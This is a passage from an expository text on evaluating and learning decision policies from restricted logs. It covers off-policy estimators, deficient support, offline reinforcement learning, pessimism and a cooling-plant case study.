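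The researchers compared two ways of learning the service rates. A greedy agent always followed its current estimates and updated them after every completed service. LASED deliberately sent customers to both servers when it had too few measurements, and updated its estimates only when the system was empty. With two equally fast servers and a starting estimate that made one look ten times as fast, the greedy agent made fewer routing mistakes, and its advantage grew with the load. When the queue at one server grew long, the greedy agent sent customers to the other, so it explored without being designed to. At 90% of capacity, long busy periods delayed LASED's updates.

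In quiet conditions, the greedy agent could get stuck. In one simulation, customers arrived at a rate of 1 and the servers worked at rates of 5 and 10, but the agent initially estimated the faster server's rate at 0.1. It therefore calculated that the faster server should be used only when about 50 customers had gathered at the slower one. That almost never happens at such a light load, so the agent kept sending everyone to the slower server. LASED's forced exploration soon corrected the error.

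Freezing the estimates after a quiet period is also risky. When van Kempen and colleagues fixed both service-rate estimates about 1% from their true values, routing mistakes kept accumulating, and did so faster at higher loads. However, they counted mistakes rather than measuring the added delay. With errors that small, the estimated and true rates lead to different routing choices only when the expected delays are within about 3% of each other, so each mistake adds little delay.

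### Testing whether off-peak results will transfer

An operator can check before relying on quiet-hour results at the peak.

1. Identify what the agent will carry over. If it is a ranking, such as "one chiller is better than two", the ranking itself must hold at the peak. If it is a set of measured rates, the best action may change, but the rates and the formula that uses them must still be right.

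2. Sort the quiet-hour results by load and see whether the gap between the options changes. In the chiller model, the advantage of one chiller falls from 40 kW at 200 tons to 10 kW at 400. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at 467 tons, close to the true crossover at 447, so the night-time data contain a warning. A steady gap is less informative, because a tower can work perfectly until the moment it is full.

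3. Compare the options under peak conditions, with dummy load if possible and otherwise in a small live trial. The trial only has to confirm a ranking. If single results have a standard deviation σ and the smallest difference worth detecting is Δ, about 8σ²/Δ² independent trials of each option bring the standard error of the difference down to half of Δ. When σ and Δ are equal, that means eight trials of each.

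4. Find out whether a wrong choice could prolong the peak. If it could, the agent needs a way to change course while the system is still busy, since the next quiet period may not come.

Off-peak results support the agent's choices only up to the highest load at which it compared the options, unless the operator can recreate peak load, run a trial during the peak, or use a well-tested formula to predict peak results from off-peak ones.

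## Judging a new policy from restricted logs

An operator who doesn't want to risk a live trial at the peak can try to calculate from existing logs how well a new policy would do, which is called off-policy evaluation. The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy, and the policy being judged is the target policy. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment from past records because a randomised trial would be slow, expensive or unethical.

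Take a contextual bandit, where actions don't affect later situations. Let b(a | x) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation x, π(a | x) the same probability for the target policy, and q(x, a) the mean reward. The value of the target policy is its average reward:

V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a | x) · q(x, a) ]

The log has n entries, each with a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ. We assume for now that each situation is as common in the log as it will be when the new policy is used, so only the choice of actions differs.

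### Four estimators

The direct method fits a model q̂ of the rewards and averages its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a)

This is unbiased if the model's predictions are right, on average, for everything the target policy would do, including actions missing from the log.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no model of the rewards. It reweights the logged rewards by how much more often the target policy would have taken each action:

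V_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

If the behaviour policy took an action one time in ten and the target policy always takes it, IPS counts each logged instance of that action ten times. IPS is unbiased if the recorded probabilities are correct and the behaviour policy has full support, meaning that b(a | x) is above zero wherever π(a | x) is. Taufiq also requires no unmeasured confounding, which means that whoever chose the logged actions must not have used information about the outcome that the log lacks. If engineers tried configuration B only on nights when they expected little traffic, and the log omits their forecasts, B will look better than it is. An agent that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded situation, avoids this problem.

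Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries:

V_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Under full support, the weights average 1 in the long run, but in any one log their average may be higher or lower by chance. The division corrects for that. The result has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows if there is full support.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged rewards to correct it:

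V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_a π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

If the model is right, the corrections average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right and there is full support, the corrections cancel the model's errors on average. The estimator is therefore unbiased in either case, as long as the analyst fits the model on separate data.

### Rewards that the log omits

Restricted exploration removes full support. In situation x, the log contains action a with probability b(a | x), so the average IPS estimate is

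E[V_IPS] = E_x [ Σ_{a: b(a|x)>0} b(a | x) · (π(a | x) / b(a | x)) · q(x, a) ]

The two b's cancel, which leaves the target policy's reward from logged actions only. Subtracting the true value gives the bias:

bias = −E_x [ Σ_{a: b(a|x)=0} π(a | x) · q(x, a) ]

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate omits exactly the reward the target policy would earn from actions the behaviour policy never took. The omitted amount does not depend on the length of the log, n, so collecting more of the same data does not reduce it.

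Suppose half of all hours are peak hours. The behaviour policy always uses configuration A in peak hours and picks A or B with equal probability in quiet hours. A earns 0.6 on average at any hour, while B earns 0.8 in quiet hours and 0.2 in peak hours. Always using B therefore earns an average of 0.5, less than the 0.6 from always using A.

In 1,000 hours, the agent uses B for about 250 hours, all of them quiet. Each of these hours has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the weights add up to 500 and the weighted rewards add up to 250 × 2 × 0.8 = 400.

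| Estimate of "always B" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 400 / 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 400 / 500 | 0.8 |
| Direct method, with a model that ignores load | 0.8 in every hour | 0.8 |
| Doubly robust, with the same model | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 |
| True value | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.5 |

Based on three of the four estimates, the operator would replace A with B. IPS ranks the two correctly, but only because it counts every missing reward as zero, which is the worst possible reward on this scale. If the operator had subtracted 1 from every reward, so that each hour was scored from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), IPS would count missing rewards as the best possible. It would then give −0.1, which is 0.9 on the original scale, and B would appear far better than A.

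The usual measure of uncertainty does not reveal the error. If each hour is either a success or a failure, the standard error of the IPS estimate after 1,000 hours is about 0.025, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.45. The interval already excludes the true value, and with more data it narrows around 0.4.

The average weight does reveal the missing support, as it does when the weights apply to situations. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight's expected value is 1 minus the share of the target policy's choices that have no support. Here it is 0.5, and self-normalisation hides this shortfall from 1. An operator can also evaluate the peak on its own, where IPS gives exactly 0 for B and self-normalised IPS gives 0/0, which is hard to overlook.

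### Bounds in place of a single number

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the logs still put bounds on the value of "always B". Quiet hours contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and peak hours contribute between 0 and 0.5, so the value lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Even unlimited quiet-hour data would not narrow this interval, because its width comes from missing support, not noise. Statisticians call this partial identification.

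Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) use the same split in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They estimate the supported part of a policy's value with a standard method such as IPS and bound the rest. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that bounds are the correct answer in such cases and that blaming them on a weak method is a mistake.

The bounds' usefulness depends on the size of the gap. The interval for B includes A's 0.6, so the operator cannot tell which is better. If only 10% of hours were peak hours, B would be worth between 0.72 and 0.82 and would beat A on average even in the worst case, though it would still be the wrong choice at the peak. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) makes the same point about medical and social treatments, where worst-case bounds are informative when the group without comparable data is small relative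 to the effect measured in everyone else.

Further assumptions narrow the interval. If the operator is sure that B never does better under heavier load, B earns at most 0.8 at the peak and the upper bound falls to 0.8. Khan and colleagues mainly study a limit L on how fast the mean reward can change as the situation changes. Suppose that quiet hours have a load of 0.3 and peak hours 0.8. With L = 1, B's reward can fall by at most 0.5 between them, to 0.3, so "always B" is worth between 0.55 and 0.9. The true value, 0.5, lies outside this interval because B's reward actually falls by 0.6, more than the limit allows. With L = 1.5, the interval is 0.425 to 0.9, which contains the true value but is barely narrower than the interval with no limit.

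The data can sometimes show that a limit is too strict. Khan and colleagues converted a public dataset on yeast into a decision problem with four actions, then removed from the behaviour policy any action with a probability below 5%. When they assumed L = 1, the rewards in the supported region broke the limit once the samples were large. With L = 5 and 10,000 observations, the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 98% of trials. But L = 5 is very loose, because it allows two cases that differ by 0.2 in one of the eight variables, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to have completely different rewards. The check also covers only the supported region, so it would miss a sudden drop at the peak.

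### Three remedies and a test

The danger grows when a program searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate, because a single policy with poor support can rank first. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices have no support and each would earn −1, IPS omits their contribution of −0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1 too. The program may then pick the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

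They compare three remedies.

- Restricting the actions: the program may not take an action in a situation where the behaviour policy never took it. IPS is then unbiased. However, the program has to consult the old policy before every decision, and it can never choose a better action that the old policy ignored.
- Extrapolating the rewards: the analyst fills in a reward for each unlogged action, either the worst possible one or a model's prediction. The bias is then the average error of these figures, weighted by how often the target policy takes the actions. The doubly robust estimator fills in predictions automatically.
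- Restricting the policies: the program may take unlogged actions, but only for a limited share of its choices. It can enforce the limit through the average weight, which requires only the logged probabilities.

In the example of A and B, the first remedy leads to the best policy, which uses B in quiet hours and A at the peak. The log supports both choices, and IPS correctly estimates the policy's value at 0.7. This works because the behaviour policy happened to use the better configuration at the peak. If B had been better then, the operator would not have found out.

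Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on two datasets. The first was CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The policy labelled each image and received a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The log recorded only the reward for the chosen label. The behaviour policy, a briefly trained neural network, was right 57% of the time. The second dataset described each credit-card transaction with 28 numbers. The researchers used 20 of these as the situation and the other eight as the rewards for eight possible actions. The behaviour policy received an average reward of 0.71 on this dataset. They then made both behaviour policies less random and set every action probability below 1% to zero, which left up to about 80% of actions unsupported.

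Plain IPS did worse as support shrank, and much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best ones. The doubly robust method and restricting the policies both did well. With restricted policies, accuracy on the images was 88.4% when 43% of actions lacked support and 84.7% when 81% did. (The paper's table calls these figures error rates, but the best method has the highest figures.) On the credit-card data, the average reward fell only from 0.793 with full support to 0.759 with 80% of actions unsupported.

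The doubly robust method and the other model-based methods became much less accurate when the researchers hid some of the input features from their models. Restricting the policies involves no such model, so its accuracy did not change. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policies for most practical uses, especially where the model may be wrong.

Restricted logs probably look better in these results than they would under a night-time restriction. The researchers removed the labels to which a partly trained network assigned the lowest probabilities, and most of those were wrong anyway. A rule that allows B only at night removes it from the peak whether or not it works well there.

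### What can stand in for the missing data

Later methods fill the gap with other information, and each is as reliable as the assumption that links this information to the missing cases.

Many companies log data with deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) uses the cases near such a policy's cut-off. The Japanese online marketplace Mercari used a model to predict how much a coupon would affect each new customer's purchases, and offered the coupon to customers whose predicted effect was in the top 80%. Customers just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so comparing them shows the coupon's effect. To apply the result to everyone else, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in mean reward between any two actions is the same in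 every situation.

In a simulation built so that this was true, their method had a typical error of about 0.06, against 0.34 for a direct method with the wrong model. At Mercari, customers with coupons spent less than those without, by about 17% of average spending, apparently because the policy tended to give coupons to people who were unlikely to buy. Near the cut-off, the coupon seemed to raise spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a band of customers the researchers included, though the result for the narrowest band was very uncertain. Narita and colleagues note that without the assumption of equal differences, their estimates support only a slight lowering of the cut-off. The assumption is badly wrong in the example of A and B. B beats A by 0.2 in quiet hours, so the method would apply the same gap at the peak, put B at 0.8 there too, and again value "always B"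 at 0.8.

Randomness in users' clicks can help evaluate a new policy even when the logging policy is deterministic. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) consider a website that always lists three products in the same order. Five of the six possible orders never appear in the log, so IPS cannot evaluate them. But users sometimes click on the second or third product. If 20% of users click on the third product under the old policy and 48% would under the new one, the method counts each logged purchase of it 2.4 times. The estimate is unbiased if the click probabilities are right, if every product that could get clicks under the new policy could also get them under the old one, and if a product's value after a click does not depend on the rest of the list. The method cannot evaluate a product that the website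 never showed.

Another source is data from elsewhere, such as a second hospital or another operator's network that has used B at the peak. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) presents a method that pools logs from a group of similar sites and uses a model to adjust for their differences. The estimate is unbiased if each action has been tried at one or more sites in the group and the model correctly predicts how the rewards for that action differ between sites. Natsubori and colleagues do not expect the second condition to hold exactly. In tests on data from a video app, with only one log entry per action at the site of interest, their method's mean squared error was about a seventh of the best alternative's. However, the ten simulated sites differed only in their mix of users and their behaviour policies. A given user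 liked a given video equally at every site, so the tests left out the kind of difference that would mislead an operator most.

The same experiments show why poor support is easy to miss. As the researchers removed more actions from the log, IPS estimates became more biased but also less noisy, so their total error did not rise quickly.

Knowledge about the actions or the system can also compensate for missing data. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information* uses extra information about the actions to estimate the value of unlogged ones. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026), on medical treatment strategies, uses data for patient histories that have support and a mechanistic model for the rest. It treats histories with probabilities below a small threshold as unsupported. Raising the threshold reduces noise but increases reliance on the model. A network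 operator could use the queue formula as the mechanistic model.

Often the simplest solution is to collect a small amount of the missing data. If the agent used B in 1% of peak hours, IPS would be unbiased again, but each of those hours would have a weight of 100. After 1,000 hours, with about five peak hours of B, the mean squared error would be roughly 0.011, the same as without any peak data. After 10,000 hours, with about 50 peak hours of B, it would be 0.001, compared with 0.01 without them. Those 50 hours would reduce the operator's total reward by about 20 units, out of some 6,500. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a threshold for deciding whether to include an action. If the agent would take the action with a probability above the threshold, including it reduces the error. Below the threshold, whether including it helps depends on the case.

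### Sequences of decisions

When actions affect later states, a log can have full support on paper and almost none in practice. To evaluate a policy over a whole sequence, IPS multiplies the weights of all the steps:

w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy is a fixed plan of 20 steps. A logged sequence matches the plan with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching sequence has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other sequence has a weight of zero. Even with a million logged sequences, there is a 39% chance that none matches, which would make the estimate zero.

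In a Markov decision process, the analyst can avoid this multiplication because only the present state matters for what comes next. The analyst needs only the ratio ω(s) of how often each state s occurs under the target policy to how often it occurs under the behaviour policy. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, start from a doubly robust estimator that uses this ratio to correct a model of long-run rewards with weighted data from single steps. Earlier guarantees for this estimator require ω(s) to stay below a fixed limit in every state.

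Mehrabi and Wager point out that even a simple queue can violate this requirement. If the server is busy a share ρ of the time, the probability of finding n customers is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.8 under a target policy that attracts more customers. Then

ω(n) = (0.2 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.5ⁿ) = 0.4 × 1.6ⁿ

The ratio is about 44 for ten customers and 4,800 for twenty, and it has no upper limit. Long queues are rare in the log but have very large weights.

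Mehrabi and Wager cap ω(s) at a level that rises as the log gets longer. The cap introduces some bias but prevents a few entries from dominating the estimate, and both kinds of error shrink with more data. How fast they shrink depends on how often extreme ratios occur. By their formula, halving the typical error in this queue takes about 8.6 times as much data, compared with four times in ordinary problems, provided that the estimates of ω and of long-run rewards are accurate enough. For a broad class of processes, no method can achieve a faster rate.

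This helps when busy states are rare in the log but not when they are absent. Mehrabi and Wager still require that, in every state, the behaviour policy takes each of the target policy's actions with some minimum relative frequency. The ratio ω(s) must also be finite, which rules out logs from nights when the queue never grew as long as it would under the target policy.

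## Learning a new policy from restricted logs

In offline reinforcement learning, a program searches for a good policy using a fixed log, with no further interaction. As in the bandit problems of the previous section, it can choose a policy only because the log contains little data about it. When actions affect later states, an error in the estimated value of one untried action can also distort the estimates for actions that the log covers well.

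### How one overestimate spreads

Many of these programs learn an action value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. Each log entry contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning, a standard method, goes through the entries repeatedly and moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

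This step is the Bellman update. The reward comes from the log, but the second term is the program's own estimate of the rewards that follow. Computing one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The maximum covers all the actions available in s′, including those never logged there. A neural network produces values for these too, based on what it has learned about other states and actions.

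Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values learned for state-action pairs that are missing from the data. Rare pairs also cause errors, because a few outcomes can misrepresent the true probabilities and because training gives these pairs little weight.

Suppose a network operator's log covers the afternoon, the early evening and the peak, but contains only configuration A. At the peak, A is worth 6 and the untried B is worth 2, but the program estimates B at 9. It therefore values the peak at 9 instead of 6. With γ = 0.9, it overrates A in the early evening by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and A in the afternoon by 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. Even thousands of accurate readings for A in both periods would not correct this, because the error comes from the estimate of what happens later.

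The errors do not have to lean upwards to begin with. If ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. Repeated updates then add these excesses together. If the program always rates some untried action 1 point above the best logged one, it ends up overrating the logged actions by

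γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is 99 points when γ is 0.99.

An agent that could still explore would try B at the peak, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but one learning from a fixed log gets no new rewards to correct its overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can be useful to an agent that explores, because they lead it to try unfamiliar actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated robot that learns to hop. They trained new agents on a million steps of data from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, one that was still learning, or a trained expert. In every case the new agent did much worse than the one that had collected the data, although both used the same algorithm. Even with the expert's data, the new agent soon drifted towards actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates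 grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), considers only actions that resemble those in the log. If the number of states is finite and actions have no random effects, a simple version of BCQ provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later compared algorithms on several Atari games, using logs from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ did best of the algorithms tested.

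### Coverage of the best policy

A log does not have to cover everything. It mainly has to cover what a good policy would do. The concentrability coefficient measures how far it falls short, and Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

C* = max over h, s, a of d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

Here d_h(s, a) is the probability that the best policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) is the probability of the same combination in the data. If the best policy uses B at the peak 50% of the time and this combination makes up 1% of the log, C* is at least 50. The larger C* is, the more data the program needs to reach the same accuracy.

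If the log never shows B at the peak, C* is infinite. Steier concludes that consistent improvement is then impossible from the data alone. The learned policy may still be good if the program guesses correctly, if the missing combination matters little to the total reward, or if the operator supplies outside knowledge.

An operator cannot calculate C* exactly, because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. Steier suggests substitutes such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes. The operator needs no estimate if evening comes whatever the agent does and the log contains no evenings, because C* is then infinite.

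Some guarantees require the ratio to stay below a limit for every possible policy, not only the best one. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where some policy can reach almost any position, so the log would have to cover almost all of them. Real logs are more like recordings of human drivers, which cover only what those drivers do.

Even a varied log may not be enough when decisions come in long sequences. Che reports a theorem about problems in which the value of every policy is a linear function of d known features and the log varies in all of them. In ordinary prediction, a manageable number of examples would then be enough. In some decision problems with H steps, however, any method needs on the order of

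(d/2)^H

examples. With ten features, that is about 10 million for ten steps and 95 trillion for twenty. One reason is that errors in the bootstrapped estimates can multiply from step to step. The theorem describes the worst case, and many problems are easier, but it limits the comfort an operator can take from having the right kind of formula. Knowing that long-run values are linear in some features is much weaker knowledge than the queue formula, which describes the system itself.

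### Two learners with the same data

In the Hopper experiments, one of the new agents learned at the same time as the agent collecting the data, and from the same log entries, but still did much worse. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this systematically in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements learned to see properly.

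The researchers paired two agents that used Double-DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks. The active agent played an Atari game and learned from its own experience. The passive agent had the same design and received the same training examples in the same order, but did not influence the play. The only other difference was the random initial weights of their networks.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did far worse than the active agent, a result the researchers call the tandem effect. The two agents gave similar values to the moves that the active agent usually made, but agreed much less about the alternatives. After 100 million steps, their preferred moves differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

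Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It learns towards the active agent's value estimates instead of its own | Overestimation disappears, but performance improves only a little |
| The active agent makes more random moves | It does substantially better relative to the active agent |
| The game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the last one | No substantial change |
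| It learns from a larger store of past play | Its performance mostly falls behind later, but still falls behind |
| It trains more often on the same data | It does worse |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |
| It trains only its last layer and shares the others with the active agent | It does about as well as the active agent |

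Bootstrapping makes the problem worse but is not its main cause. When the value estimates were changed so that both agents learned towards the same target values, the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Randomness helped only when it added new moves to the data, which a game that repeats old moves does not do.

In another experiment, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained agent. The researchers froze the original and let the copy continue learning from games that the original played. Although the copy began with a good policy and data from that same policy, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the copy only had to learn to predict the scores that the original went on to achieve, which involves no bootstrapping and no maximum over actions. The copy's predictions were accurate for the original's usual moves but wrong for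 moves that the original rarely made, and the copy had to compare the two to choose its own moves.

Ostrovski and colleagues therefore attribute the effect mainly to flexible networks that extrapolate badly from data with poor coverage. The effect occurred even though the active agent made some random moves, which gave every move some chance of appearing in the data. Many moves were still too rare to correct the passive agent's mistakes.

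The result is specific to its time and set-up. Double-DQN has no protection against extrapolation error, and the passive agent normally learned from only the latest million steps. Earlier researchers had trained good policies offline from complete records of 200 million steps, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the size of those records explains the difference. An operator with a long log of many different policies is better placed than one with a log of a single policy, even if neither operator lets the new agent explore.

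### Penalising actions that the log does not cover

The usual reply to extrapolation error is pessimism: the program lowers its estimate for each action according to how little it knows about it. In the form that Che describes,

Q_pessimistic(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · U(s, a)

where U measures uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the program can count how often each combination occurs in the log, U is roughly proportional to 1/√n for a combination with n entries.

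This usually stops the program from choosing an action that did well by luck. Suppose that configuration A has a true average reward of 0.6 and 400 entries, while B has a true average of 0.5 and only four entries. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, and B will have the higher observed average in about 42% of logs. If the program subtracts two standard errors from each average before comparing them, it chooses B in about 2% of logs.

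Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a guarantee for this approach. In a bandit, the proof takes one line. Let μ(a) be an action's true average reward, m(a) its average in the log, and Γ(a) a penalty at least as large as the gap between them. If the program picks the action â with the highest m(a) − Γ(a), and a* is the best action, then

μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

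The program therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. It does not matter how poorly the log covers the bad actions. For sequences of decisions, the corresponding limit is

loss ≤ 2 Σ_h E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy would go through. This holds whenever the penalties are large enough everywhere, which the program can arrange with high probability. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

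The guarantee is useful only if the log covers the best policy reasonably well. If the log never includes the best action at the peak, the penalty on that action has to be as large as the whole range of possible rewards, and the limit on the loss is too loose to be useful. The proof also assumes that the log comes from the same environment in which the agent will work. Under concept shift, a penalty based on the number of entries can be too small.

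Pessimism also works better when the agent can avoid unfamiliar states. A robot can stay out of an unexplored corridor, but a network agent cannot avoid the evening. If the log contains no evenings, A and B both get the maximum penalty there, so the penalty does not help the agent choose between them. The operator has to supply a fallback, such as the old configuration. If the log contains evenings only with A, pessimism keeps the agent on A even if B is better.

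Choosing the strength of the penalty is also a practical problem. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) tested TD3+BC, an algorithm that balances the estimated value of an action against its distance from the actions in the log. They varied the weight on estimated value over nine datasets from simulated moving robots, where a score of 100 is about expert level. The average score was 66.6 for weights up to 1.5, 41.9 for weights between 1.5 and 10, and 19.3 for weights between 10 and 40. Too much caution also lowered the score, but by less, with an average of 62.6 at a weight of 0.1.

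Choi and colleagues did better by training a chain of four policies, each constrained to stay close to the one before. In the middle range of weights, the last policy averaged 79.9. The first policy, which stayed closest to the log and supplied the actions for the Bellman updates, averaged only about 9 points less. It therefore already had most of the gain over ordinary TD3+BC, probably because the value estimates relied less on unfamiliar actions.

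### The case against a cautious policy

Some researchers think pessimism solves the wrong problem if the agent can learn after deployment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with two slot machines. The log contains only plays of machine 0, which pays out half the time. A set of models trained on the log made similar predictions for machine 0, but the uncertainty was about ten times as large for machine 1. With a strong enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent played machine 0 in all 100 rounds, however good machine 1 was.

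The researchers trained an agent without the penalty on many possible payout rates for machine 1. It learned to try the unfamiliar machine briefly and then stay with the better one. If ten tries are enough to decide, the agent wins about 90 of 100 rounds when machine 1 pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 when it pays out only 10% of the time. The cautious agent wins about 50 in either case, so trying machine 1 risks losing about four wins for the chance of gaining about 40.

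Removing the penalty brings back the overestimates in longer problems. Ni and colleagues counter them by letting the agent practise long sequences of steps inside learned models of the environment. If the program adds up predicted rewards over H steps before it uses its estimate of the remaining value, it multiplies any error in that estimate by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for five steps and 0.007 for 500. But the models' own errors accumulate over long sequences, so the program stops a sequence when their predictions differ too much.

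On 33 standard datasets, the method did about as well overall as the leading cautious algorithms and achieved the best results to date on seven. It typically trained on predicted sequences of 64 to 512 steps, and versions limited to short sequences failed because of severe overestimation. Extrapolation error can therefore be limited without pessimism, but this method needs models that predict well over long sequences.

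Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the objection to states outside the data. They argue that cautious training rarely prepares a policy for such states, so the policy may be brittle when the agent reaches them. Small errors can lead an agent to these states even if the environment has not changed. They want the offline stage to produce a policy that remembers recent results, keeps promising but untested actions available and corrects itself. Their position paper relies on arguments and earlier results and does not include a new test of brittleness at the peak. They also accept that some caution may be necessary, especially where the stakes are high.

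The choice of policy depends largely on whether the operator will let the agent experiment after deployment. Ten trial rounds on a slot machine cost little, but an operator who ruled out peak-time experiments because they could cut off customers would face the same risk from an agent that plans to learn at the peak. If the operator still refuses to allow such experiments, the agent cannot benefit from B's possible advantages, and a cautious policy with a tested fallback is the better choice.

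### A cooling agent that needed its own data

Luo and colleagues faced these problems in a commercial cooling project. They wanted an agent to reduce the energy use of two working cooling plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent would choose settings such as water temperatures and flow rates. The researchers had no accurate simulator and less than a year of logs, recorded while a fixed, hand-written rule controlled the plant.

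The rule always made the same choice in the same situation and left many settings unchanged throughout the log. Neural networks trained on these data often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the other measurements, such as temperatures. Their prediction errors were low because the settings hardly varied. But an agent that chooses between settings needs to know how changing one affects energy use.

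A little algebra shows why the log could not teach them this. Suppose that the rule sets the water temperature to a = f(s) in state s, and that q(s, a) predicts energy use correctly. Then

q(s, a) + k · (a − f(s))

fits every entry in the log equally well for any number k, because a − f(s) is always zero. Different values of k give different answers about whether a colder or warmer setting would save energy, and held-back data from the same rule cannot decide between them.

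The team therefore tested the networks by taking a real situation, changing one setting while keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. In one test, they moved a chiller's temperature setting up and down by 0.5°F. They derived a few dozen expected changes from expert knowledge and careful comparisons within the old data, and combined the test results into a single score. This score, rather than prediction error, became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

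The researchers also used the tests to guide their repairs. They cut the networks' input measurements from 176 to 50, keeping those that mattered for the predictions and removing some that could hide the effects of the settings. They also let different parts of the network use different inputs. Some changes increased the prediction error, but the researchers accepted this to get better answers about the settings.

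The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team then discarded the rule's data and trained only on data the agent had collected while running the plant, even though the rule's log was about ten times as large. According to the team, the rule's choices were so closely tied to conditions that the networks could not separate the pumps' effect from everything else. They could not test this explanation, or measure how much each repair contributed, because conditions kept changing and the live experiments were too short.

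The agent used the disagreement among ten networks as a measure of uncertainty. About 95% of the time, it acted cautiously, choosing the setting with the best predicted result after a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5%, it explored by giving a bonus for disagreement and choosing at random, with higher-scoring settings more likely. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and avoid settings that it expected to break any of 24 limits on the plant's condition. The operators could return control to the rule at any time. The team retrained the networks every day, adding the latest data.

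The live test at each site lasted three months, with the agent and the rule controlling the plant on alternate days. Engineers had tuned the rule before the test, which made it harder to beat. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each change of control and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The agent used about 9% less energy than the rule at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well.

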